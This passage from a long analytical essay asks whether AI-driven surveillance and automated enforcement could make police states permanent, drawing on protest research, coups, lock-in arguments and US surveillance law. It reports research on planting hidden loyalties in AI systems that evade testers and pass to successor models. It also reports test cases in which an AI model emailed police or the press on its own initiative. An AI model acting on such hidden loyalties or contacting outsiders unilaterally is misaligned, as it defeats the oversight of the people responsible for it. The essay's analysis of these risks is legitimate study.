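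The calculation would be wrong if surveillance changed which protests happen. If it mainly stopped the large, organised ones, the calculation would understate how much it protects the regime. But people with a minor complaint about a landfill or an unpaid wage are probably the easiest to deter, because they have the least reason to accept the risk. Beraja and colleagues cite work suggesting that reports of such local unrest help China's central government find out what its officials conceal. Without small protests, the leaders would learn about a problem later, when more people were angry about it.

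If a government faces ten protests a year and each has a 0.1% chance of bringing it down, the total risk is about 1% a year. Halving the number of protests halves that risk only if the remaining five are no more dangerous than before. If each becomes twice as likely to bring the government down, because complaints have built up unseen, the risk is still about 1%.

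## Whether a government could do without human enforcers

Iran's leaders survived the uprising of January 2026 because enough armed men obeyed orders to shoot. All rulers depend on enforcers, meaning the police, soldiers and officials who carry out their orders. To clear a square, a president needs generals to pass on the order, drivers to bring the troops and soldiers to advance on the crowd. Any of them may stall, go home or change sides. The fourth premise is that machines could do the enforcers' work. If so, people who already cannot organise because the state watches them too closely could no longer hope that soldiers would refuse to shoot them.

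### What happens when soldiers refuse

In July 2024 students in Bangladesh protested against quotas for government jobs, and security forces fired on them. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died in about six weeks. On 4 August the army's commanders decided that their soldiers would not shoot civilians to enforce a curfew. Crowds marched on the capital the next day, and Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister for 15 years, fled to India.

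China's leaders also ordered troops into Beijing in May 1989 to end the protests around Tiananmen Square, and General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. The party replaced him, and a court martial later sent him to prison. His army went in under other officers, alongside units from distant provinces, and on the night of 3 June the troops shot their way to the square.

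The party could replace one general because the others still obeyed, but Hasina had nobody to send against her own army. Soldiers face much the same problem as the people in Granovetter's imaginary crowd. A soldier who refuses alone may go to prison, but if his whole division refuses, few people are left to arrest him. An army can therefore look loyal and then suddenly stop obeying.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupying powers for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Members of the security forces defected in about half of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded. This does not show how often defection decided the result. Soldiers may desert a ruler because they see that he is already losing, which would make defection look more important than it was. But a ruler who suspects that the army will refuse may resign without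 ordering it to act, so no defection is recorded.

### The argument that machines would obey

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be. He argues that powerful AI would remove this constraint. His most extreme example is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. He accepts that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous and can do only a tiny fraction of this.

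Amodei worries most that too few people would have their "fingers on the button" of such weapons. A handful of people, or just one, could use a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He fears this in democracies too, because tools that need few operators could bypass the safeguards that stop armed forces from turning on the public.

South Korea came close to testing those safeguards in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over parliament. Staff and members barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. Tokson recounts how an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and, when he pointed it at her, asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Tokson argues that an automated force would have followed its orders and would also produce no whistleblowers to expose abuses.

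A ruler's order is much more likely to be carried out when fewer people must agree to it. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd needs ten commanders to agree, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all ten obey only 35% of the time. If the order needs only two commanders, both obey 81% of the time. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. But a ruler who needs only two can also choose them more carefully and pay them more.

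*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to the seizure of power. Davidson discussed the paper on episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk. A head of state could have military AI built to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty that testers miss, and those systems might pass it on to later ones they help build. A small group could also keep a far more capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover. Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, another interview with Davidson, mentions an estimated likelihood of 10% over the next 30 years. That number deserves little weight because it is a judgement about something that has never happened.

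A ruler already in office would have an easier task than the plotters. He can buy the machines openly, describe them as crime prevention and take ten years to introduce them.

### What machines can enforce by late 2026

Other scholars doubt that better surveillance will lead to automatic obedience. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that autocrats still rely on coercion to enforce their rule, and that the henchmen who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. "Last mile" is a delivery term for the final stretch to the customer's door, which is often the hardest part to automate.

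In Russia, software can pick a face out of the crowd in a metro station, but a police officer still has to be there to stop the person. The Signal's *The other AI* (2023) describes a Reuters review of more than 2,000 court cases, which found that security cameras and face recognition had played a part in the arrests of hundreds of people. At first the police used the technology to find people who had joined demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they also began using it to intercept protesters on their way to demonstrations.

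A government can enforce some penalties without any officer having to meet the people punished or feel sorry for them. Chinese courts keep a list of people who have disobeyed a judgment, typically by not paying a debt they could afford. Booking systems check each buyer's identity number against the list, and by the end of 2018 they had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets. Under a law Russia passed in 2023, a man who ignores an electronic call-up notice can lose the right to leave the country, drive, take out a loan or register property.

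These penalties can make a person's life miserable, but they cannot physically move him. A conscript who loses his driving licence can still stay at home, and the Russian police have continued to raid gyms and hostels to find men for the army. In February 2022, lorry drivers and others blocked the centre of Ottawa in protest against Covid rules. Under the Canadian government's emergency powers, banks froze about 280 accounts without a court order. That may have persuaded some protesters to leave, but the police had to clear the rest and made nearly 200 arrests.

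Financial penalties also cost a government more as it uses them on more people. According to the summary in Journal of Democracy (2026), the economist Rabah Arezki argues that rulers cannot switch off digital payments without ruining their own economies. Freezing the accounts of 1,000 activists costs the economy almost nothing. If two million people march and the government freezes all their accounts, their landlords lose rent, shops lose customers and employers cannot pay their staff. Such penalties therefore work best against a movement that is still small. A uniformed force is more useful against a large crowd because it can disperse people without identifying them.

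Physical force is much harder to automate. According to Tokson, Chinese patrol robots scan faces in public places and follow any wanted person they recognise until the police arrive. Others can knock a suspect over or fire a net. New York's police tested a 400-pound patrol robot in the Times Square subway station, but it could not use the stairs and officers had to accompany it. In 2018, Israeli forces used human-controlled drones to drop tear gas on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border.

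| Task | What machines can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse travel | Block the sale of a ticket | Stop those who drive or walk |
| Take away money | Freeze an account | Seize cash and goods |
| Find a wanted person | Recognise and follow them | Make the arrest |
| Hold a prisoner | Watch the cells and lock the doors | Restrain, move and feed the prisoner |
| Break up a crowd | Drop tear gas from the air | Fly the drones and occupy the street |

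The main obstacle to replacing human enforcers is what the machines can do, rather than their price. A robot dog cannot handcuff a struggling man, drive him to a prison and guard him there. Boston Dynamics asked about $75,000 for its robot dog when general sales began in 2020. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost $7.5 billion, which several dictatorships could afford.

Killing is easier to automate than arrest because a drone only has to reach its target. Remotely flown drones have killed many people in the war in Ukraine. A government willing to kill thousands, as Iran's was in January 2026, might need far fewer drone pilots than soldiers to do it. The pilots could also work from another city, where protesters couldn't confront them in person. So part of the limit Amodei describes could disappear before weapons become fully autonomous. No government is known to have put down a mass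 protest this way, and one that did would still need people on the ground to reopen roads, search houses and run prisons.

### Who controls the machines

The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, presents an argument he made with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Dictators have always had to choose between capable subordinates, who may turn on them, and loyal but mediocre ones, who govern badly. AI appears to offer both ability and loyalty, and some governments are moving quickly to use it. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist and won't get arrested.

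These are office and studio jobs, which are easier to automate than riot control. But Gunitsky and Schneier's objection would also apply to police robots. Someone has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge whether that person has done it honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose the next one. An engineer could change which threats the software flags, or delay its alerts by a few hours during a revolt.

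Russia has already shown how much it needs IT specialists. When they began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. Gunitsky points out that a regime cannot know in advance which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep all its engineers content.

A small group of engineers poses a different kind of risk to a ruler than a large police force does. If 5% of 100,000 police officers refuse an order, the ruler still has 95,000. But if any one of 20 engineers could secretly disable the system, and each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 18%. A careful government could contain much of this risk by requiring a second person to approve every change, as many software companies already do. A saboteur would then need a partner, and the chance that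 at least two of the 20 would be willing is only 1.7%. They would also have to find each other without giving themselves away.

Foreign suppliers are harder for a ruler to control. Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the Emirates' largest AI data centre, for example. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 30 June. Gunitsky notes that rulers have long hired foreign guards, because foreigners have few ties to the people they may have to fight. Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid for a foreign battalion in 2011 to put down internal revolts. But a supplier's home government can cut off rented AI, which it usually cannot do with mercenaries.

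A government can avoid this dependence on foreigners by downloading a model with public weights and running it on its own computers. Such a model may be less capable than the best ones, but reading messages and matching faces do not require the best. Dependence on foreigners is therefore a greater obstacle to an autonomous army than to surveillance.

The AI system itself might also disobey. The Claude model that sometimes emailed the police or the press in Anthropic's tests was acting on evidence of wrongdoing, and a dictator's files contain a lot of such evidence. Developers can train systems to refuse unlawful orders, and a rival could give a ruler's systems the kind of hidden loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Soldiers who dislike an order will react in many different ways, but copies of one program are likely to react alike, so the ruler could face fewer small acts of disobedience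 and a greater risk that everything fails at once. He could lower that risk by buying from several suppliers, but he would then have to trust more engineers.

More capable AI may eventually maintain itself. Gunitsky spoke to a prominent researcher who expected AI systems to become fully autonomous soon. If that happened, the engineers would matter less, and the ruler's safety would depend on whether he could verify the system's actual goals. If he could, his loyalty problem would be nearly solved.

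### Watching the enforcers

A government can also make its enforcers more obedient by watching them instead of replacing them. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. States are now collecting more data on their own officials, and AI can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems. Leaders can then find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

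A government can monitor its own officers more easily than it can monitor the public. It already knows who they are, issues their phones and radios, and can make them accept monitoring as a condition of the job. This would hinder coups most, once the most common way for a dictatorship to fall, because plotters have to sound out other officers and each conversation could give them away.

The calibration dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe applies here too. If few officers are disloyal, even a good test will flag mostly loyal ones. Imprisoning everyone it flags would turn loyal officers and their friends against the ruler, and they have weapons. But he can instead move a suspect to a quiet border post or pass him over for promotion, and the officer may never learn why. A false alarm then does the government little harm, so it can flag more people.

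Officials can resist monitoring, however. Gunitsky cites a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats being monitored. The system was used to detect corruption, not disloyalty, and a ruler who feared for his life might have insisted on keeping it. Even so, the episode suggests that a government cannot easily impose surveillance on the officials it depends on.

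Monitoring is also much less effective when most of the army refuses orders. In Bangladesh, commanders told Hasina's office that the soldiers could not enforce the curfew, so there was no hidden plot for better software to expose, and she had no one to punish them with. Other refusals happen too suddenly to predict. The South Korean soldier who backed away from a woman holding his rifle probably did not know that morning that he would.

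In the next few years, a ruler could most plausibly escape this problem by automating part of the work and choosing carefully who does the rest. Chinese police departments have already hired fewer officers after buying face recognition. Suppose a ruler has 100,000 police and soldiers, and 30,000 of them would refuse to fire on a crowd. If he needs 80,000 to hold the country, the 70,000 who would obey are too few. If cameras, automatic penalties and drones allow 20,000 to do the same work, he can pick them from those 70,000, provided he can use monitoring to identify who would obey.

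He would have to keep paying the other 80,000 or dismiss them and risk leaving a large number of trained fighters with a grievance. The remaining 20,000 would still have families in the country, and fewer of them would need to change their minds to bring him down than in the larger force.

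## Whether such a regime could outlast its rulers and rivals

A ruler who controlled his country with 20,000 hand-picked enforcers would still grow old and face competition from other governments. To be permanent, a police state would have to survive both its leader's death and its foreign rivals, and the fifth premise is that AI would make this possible.

### Successors and free rivals

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether the harshest regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. He calls a government totalitarian if it tries to control every important part of life, which many police states do not attempt. Hitler's regime soon ended in military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and after Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

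Caplan concludes that such a regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the founder, and that free countries make this hard to arrange. If a regime cuts its future leaders off from the outside world, it falls behind its rivals. If it lets them travel and study, they see that people elsewhere live better, and some lose faith in the system. In extracts he published on Econlib (2005), he therefore warns that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is a move towards world government, because a world state would have no rivals.

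Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if it drops to one. If those were the only two possibilities, the 5% would imply about a one in five chance that a single government will come to rule the world. If that chance is lower, the 5% should fall almost in proportion.

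The evidence on succession is mixed. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Caplan said that if Stalin's research into extending his own life had worked, there was an 80% chance he would still be in power. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged, since most lose power in other ways. Caplan replied that fully established totalitarian rulers, unlike most dictators, usually keep power until they die. He may be right, but he is generalising from very few rulers.

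Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding that regimes usually survive a leader's death also seems to count against him, but such a death can make a regime much less brutal without ending it. The Soviet Communist Party, for example, ruled for 38 years after Stalin died without returning to terror on his scale. If technology solved the succession problem, people living in a police state would lose that chance of relief.

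North Korea is a harder case for Caplan. The Kim family has passed on power twice, in 1994 and 2011, next to a free and much richer South Korea, and has not relaxed its rule. But the country has stayed poor, as he predicted. South Korea's central bank estimates that average income is nearly 30 times higher in the South than in the North. A regime can apparently keep its successors committed for decades through isolation if it accepts poverty and has some other protection, such as nuclear weapons and a powerful ally.

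### How AI could preserve a ruler's aims

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that technology could solve the problem of succession. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

The argument that such a regime could last begins with storing what its founders want. A written constitution cannot settle every later dispute, but an AI system could question the founders at length and then judge new cases as they would have. Keeping several copies protects this record from corruption. Suppose each copy of a stored binary digit has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, and the system compares nine copies annually and restores the majority value. It loses the digit only if at least five copies are corrupted in the same year, which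 has a probability of about 126 × 0.01⁵, or one in 80 million. Two more copies make this about 27 times less likely. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so the regime would have to spread them around the world to protect them from earthquakes and saboteurs.

The next step is to have AI systems carry out those aims, in place of officials and soldiers who might change their minds. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could succeed by solving an easier version of it. The AI would need only human-level ability, and a government without competitors would have time for slow, expensive testing. To stop the systems' values from drifting as they learned, the government could frequently reset them to a tested state, or have several fresh copies vote on difficult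 cases. If some idea kept corrupting them, the government could ban it, even if that held back progress in philosophy or technology.

Finally, the institution has to prevent anyone from destroying it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so it could watch everyone else. In 2022, computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for every person would cost about $88,000 per person a year, almost seven times the world's average output per person. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, so after ten years the annual cost per person would be between about $300 and $15,000. Finnveden and colleagues add that far less surveillance would probably be enough.

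They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists. They also say the same methods could protect democracy or human rights. They are most confident that the institution could store its values and prevent disruption, and less sure that its AI systems would stay loyal. If nobody solves the alignment problem, they expect AI systems with their own aims to take power, which would end the dictator's rule without freeing his subjects.

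*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous AI agents could break the law or work against the regime, and secret police cannot frighten them into obedience. AI would also put many citizens out of work, giving them a grievance. A careful government could test its systems for years before relying on them, but one racing against foreign rivals may not have that long. A regime assumed to be dominant therefore has both protection from enemies and time to make its AI loyal.

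Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to extend its life to centuries. Existing surveillance could help a regime through the early decades, but it could not make the regime last for centuries.

### What existing surveillance can and cannot do

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says AI is already used for video surveillance, and treats permanently loyal AI supporters as a separate, later possibility. For each thing a permanent regime would need, the table likewise separates what AI already does from what it might do later.

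| What the regime needs | What AI can do by late 2026 | What would take much more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| To find opponents | Read messages, match faces and track known dissidents | Watch each person as closely as a human agent could |
| Obedient enforcers | Help fewer police do the work, and monitor them | Replace the police, the army and the engineers |
| To survive the ruler's death | Help the successor watch his rivals | Keep pursuing the dead ruler's aims |
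| To keep up with other countries | Speed up the work of human researchers | Do the research without them |
| To be safe from other countries | Help armed forces choose targets and analyse data | Possibly give one state dominance over all others |

Existing surveillance systems do not bind a successor. A new leader who inherits the cameras can switch them off or use them against his predecessor's allies.

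AI surveillance and predictive policing can make a police state much harder to remove. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems in several kinds of political regime and identified features that help authoritarian rule, including pooled data, weak oversight and too much reliance on automation. These features did not depend on advanced or even accurate AI. A government can therefore entrench itself without AGI, though it would probably need something close to AGI to make its rule permanent.

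### Putting a number on the risk

In 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare estimates the risk over roughly the next century. He gives a 25% chance that technology will make permanent entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group will then try it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0031

That is about 0.3%, or one in 320. The result changes a great deal with the inputs.

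| Change to the inputs | Risk over the next century |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Technology is certain to make entrenchment possible | 1.25% |
| Technology is certain, and someone is certain to try | 5% |
| 25% of attempts succeed, instead of 5% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% of attempts succeed | 0.03% |
| All three chances are 50% | 12.5% |

The chance of success matters most because making it certain would multiply the result by 20, while making either of the other two factors certain would only quadruple it. Success is also the hardest factor to estimate, since nobody has attempted this with the necessary technology. Clare sets its probability low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist.

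80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about all three numbers, and its estimate has changed a lot. An earlier version of the article put the risk at about one in 30,000, according to David Althaus, who thought the true figure was considerably higher. The current figure, applied to each of ten centuries, gives a total risk of about 3%, close to Caplan's 5%. This agreement is weak evidence, because both numbers are guesses about slightly different outcomes.

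### One country or the whole world

The calculation counts only regimes that gain a decisive advantage over their rivals. Elsewhere in the article, 80,000 Hours says a totalitarian government might instead entrench itself in one large, powerful country, with technology it has invented, bought or stolen. It thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

By a rough calculation, the regime would have about a 0.2% chance of falling each year if AI removed every threat except foreign force, which caused 4% of past endings. Its median life would be 350 years, and it would have a one in seven chance of lasting 1,000. To be 95% likely to last 1,000 years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 20,000, nearly 40 times lower. Nuclear weapons would reduce the danger of invasion, but perhaps not by enough to keep the risk that low for 1,000 years. A police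 state with free neighbours could therefore be impossible to overthrow from within for centuries and still not be permanent.

Neighbours can also weaken a regime without attacking it. In the summer of 1989 Hungary, itself still communist, opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans escaped through it to the West. Their departure helped set off the protests that brought down the East German government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that nobody could leave a world state for a freer country.

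But rivals help only if they offer a better alternative. Caplan told 80,000 Hours that totalitarianism might be stable in a world divided among several totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Noahpinion's *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century* (2020) suggests that technology could push the world in that direction if social media destabilises democracies while AI gives totalitarian governments tighter control. Egorov and Sonin (2024) note that nearly half the world's people live under non-democratic rule and that authoritarian countries' share of world output has been rising, largely because of China. A rising Chinese Communist Party official today probably has less reason to envy the West than a Soviet official had in 1985.

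### Errors that nobody may correct

A government that punishes criticism may keep making the same mistake. Beauchamp (2001) describes how the agronomist Trofim Lysenko drew unjustified conclusions from careless experiments and became the symbol of a Soviet campaign to make science fit Marxist doctrine. The authorities imprisoned the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in custody in 1943. In 1948 they effectively banned modern genetics, and Soviet biology suffered for decades.

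The Soviet state survived this, as the Chinese Communist Party survived the famine of 1959–61, in which its policies killed tens of millions of people. A government can survive policies that are disastrous for its population. Rulers also tend to protect the knowledge they depend on. In 1949 Soviet officials called off a similar campaign against modern physics, reportedly because the atomic bomb project needed that physics.

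Changes of leader helped correct both mistakes. Lysenko lost his influence after Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, and China abandoned collective farming only after Mao's death. An AI system that faithfully continued a ruler's policies would remove this form of correction. So technology that solved the succession problem could make accumulated errors worse.

Finnveden and colleagues' proposal partly avoids this because an AI system could keep its goals fixed while updating its beliefs. If the founder wanted large harvests, the system could measure them by satellite, without relying on frightened officials, and drop a farming method that failed. But if he had made the method part of his doctrine, the system would have to keep using it even when the evidence showed it was failing. The system would also need honest data about people, and Yang's work on censorship suggests that repression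 makes such data scarce.

Mistakes are most dangerous to a regime when a rival can take advantage of them. A world state would have no rivals, so it could remain poor and mistaken for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable if it accepted complete stagnation. But a government run by AI could decline only so far, because it would have to keep making chips and generating electricity, which requires more knowledge than running an empire of farmers and tax collectors.

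### Whether repression slows innovation

Caplan considers totalitarian societies uncreative, which would be a serious weakness for a regime with free rivals. The Soviet record is mixed. Sergei Korolev, a former prisoner of Stalin's labour camps, led the team that launched the first satellite in 1957. Yet a decade later the government decided to copy IBM's machines for its main line of computers. A dictatorship can concentrate talented people on one goal its leaders choose, but it seems to do worse when progress depends on many people trying things the leaders have not thought of.

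A "smart" autocracy tries to avoid this weakness by giving businesses and scientists considerable freedom while keeping control of politics. China, the leading example, has let private companies grow and millions of students go abroad, and its police contracts have helped face-recognition companies develop more software. This is strong evidence that political repression does not rule out rapid technical progress.

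But the freedom that produces growth also creates people with money and influence. Fortune (2026) explains that economic liberalisation can make a dictator's existing allies fear losing influence to a new business class or to opposition leaders. If those allies are strong enough to stage a coup, the ruler may crack down on the opposition to reassure them. The state may also turn on the entrepreneurs. In November 2020, days after Jack Ma publicly criticised Chinese regulators, they stopped Ant Group, the financial company he founded, from selling shares. Investors and founders can see from such cases that success does not protect a company from the state.

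A smart autocracy also remains exposed to the influences that Caplan thinks erode belief among future leaders. It needs foreign research, customers and equipment, so it cannot isolate its elite as North Korea does. AI that could do research without people would remove much of this dilemma by letting a regime keep its subjects ignorant and still advance. But free countries would presumably have such AI too, so it would not by itself put the regime ahead.

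### Surveillance as protection from catastrophe

People might accept a world state with universal surveillance because they feared something worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been useful or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could make a city-destroying weapon from ordinary materials, and one person in a million wanted to use it, there would be about 8,000 potential attackers worldwide. Threats of punishment would not deter them all, so governments would have to catch the rest while they were still preparing.

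Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and send anything suspicious to a human officer. At $140 per person a year, this would take less than 1% of world output. One country that refused to monitor its people could endanger all the others, so he argues that some threats would require effective global governance as well as surveillance.

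80,000 Hours warns against reading Bostrom's argument as a call for a global surveillance state, because his conclusion depends on whether such a technology exists. Bostrom also accepts that the system could help despots and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Surveillance may not be the only defence. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one commenter noted that very good vaccines or protective equipment could stop a biological weapon without mass surveillance.

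Caplan had given a kind of answer on Econlib in 2008, 11 years before Bostrom published the argument. He warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the justification for a world government, and that uniting the world might be more dangerous than the threats it was meant to prevent. He thought the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. He added that he had never lost sleep over this possibility.

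Caplan's odds imply that uniting the world would raise the risk of lasting totalitarianism by about 25 percentage points. If totalitarianism is as bad as the catastrophe unification is meant to prevent, uniting is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 25 points over the same period. It would easily do so if anyone could destroy a city, but not if the threat were an asteroid. The 25% may be too high for a voluntary federation with elections, since it covers every way the world might unite, including conquest. Bostrom also suggests more limited measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, which governments could adopt without forming a world state or making everyone wear a camera.

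## What happens when democracies try to withdraw surveillance systems

The sixth premise is that neither laws nor a new government can undo a surveillance system once it exists. This is easiest to test in democracies, because their citizens can sue, vote and read about what the police are doing. Since 2015, US cities, states and Congress have tried many times to end or limit such systems. Some systems disappeared completely, and others were back within two years.

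### Why surveillance systems persist

Suppose a town buys licence plate cameras to help its police find stolen cars. Detectives start using them for burglaries, a neighbouring force asks for access, and an immigration officer asks a friend in the department to run a search. This is function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the one officials approved. Each new use adds people who would lose something if the town removed the cameras.

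Contracts and stored data also make withdrawal harder. A town that rents its cameras may have to pay a penalty for leaving early and may not be allowed to take them down. Switching the cameras off does not delete their recordings or the copies other agencies have made.

Agencies also come to depend on surveillance systems. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), an NPR report. That figure doesn't measure how much the agencies could have learned in other ways, and few members of Congress can find out.

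A secret surveillance programme is hard to challenge in court. To sue in an American federal court, people need "standing", which means showing that the programme has harmed them or is about to. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, but the programme's secrecy kept them from proving that the government was intercepting their messages, and in February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed their case for lack of standing.

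Politicians also fear blame. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 5.0% a year with a programme and 5.1% without it. A senator who votes to end the programme raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but faces a 5.1% chance of an attack that opponents will blame on that vote, which is about 50 times the added risk. In June 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to lapse, the Senate Republican leader's website carried a page called *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, which showed whom Republicans would blame. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), told NPR that a lapse was not a horrific risk, but that accepting any risk was irresponsible when Congress could make it zero. By that standard, Congress could never end a programme that reduced risk even slightly.

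### City and state bans

Chicago police stopped using their risk scores for people on 1 November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general reported that the scores had been unreliable and had counted arrests that never led to a conviction. The department has not publicly revived them.

The Los Angeles police have ended two prediction programmes. Operation LASER gave people points for their criminal records and contacts with officers. The police ended it in 2019, after an inspector general found that officers had applied it inconsistently. They dropped PredPol's maps in April 2020 because of the cost during the pandemic, according to the police chief. The department then adopted "data-informed community-focused policing", in which commanders still use crime data to pick places for extra attention. Local campaigners consider this the old approach under a new name, although the department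 did stop using the forecasting software.

Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, was the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its police started using the company's maps in 2011 and stopped in 2017, so the council's unanimous vote in June 2020 banned a tool they no longer used. The ban also covered face recognition, but not licence-plate readers. The city later installed those, and residents had to campaign again to get rid of them.

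New Orleans banned its police from using face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, when the city had one of the highest murder rates in the country, the council voted to allow it for investigating violent crimes. Officers could submit a picture of a suspect but could not scan crowds for wanted people. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that for about two years the police had received live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras. The police superintendent had suspended the alerts a month earlier while the department checked whether they were legal.

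From July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's specific approval. A year later, a new law let them use it to identify suspects, victims and witnesses, but required software that had scored at least 98% accuracy in federal tests and prohibited live tracking of people in public.

### The telephone records programme

After the September 2001 attacks, the NSA secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In June 2013 Edward Snowden leaked a court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' records every day. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so it could prove that the programme affected it. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled in the ACLU's case that Congress had never authorised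 the programme.

In June 2015 Congress passed a law ending the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, and the agency stopped that November. A federal oversight board had already reported that it could not find any case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Under the replacement program, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those of a suspect and the suspect's direct contacts.

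The new system was narrower in law but still collected a very large number of records. In 2017 the NSA had 40 targets and received 534 million records, including duplicates, or about 13 million per target. In 2018 it found that companies had sent records it had no right to receive, and it deleted everything it had collected under the system. It soon stopped using the system, which had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation. The legal authority expired in March 2020, nearly seven years after Snowden's leak. Federal agencies can still get similar information by buying other records about Americans from data brokers.

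### Section 702 and the deadline of April 2026

Section 702 has been much harder to end because the intelligence agencies value it far more. In 2025 it had an estimated 349,823 foreign targets, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with those targets, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

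Congress has always given the law an expiry date and, until 2026, had always renewed it in time. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie. Congress instead wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law. Searches about Americans fell by 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the FBI had begun tightening its rules before the law changed. But the 2024 law also widened the range of companies that must help with collection. The undisclosed reason was reportedly to include data centres, according to CyberScoop.

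That renewal was due to run out on 20 April 2026. House Republican leaders tried to extend the law for five years and then for 18 months, but Republicans who wanted more privacy protection helped defeat both bills. Congress then extended the law by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) reports that the bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written reasons for searches about Americans. The Senate declined to take it up, and the next day both chambers moved the deadline to 12 June.

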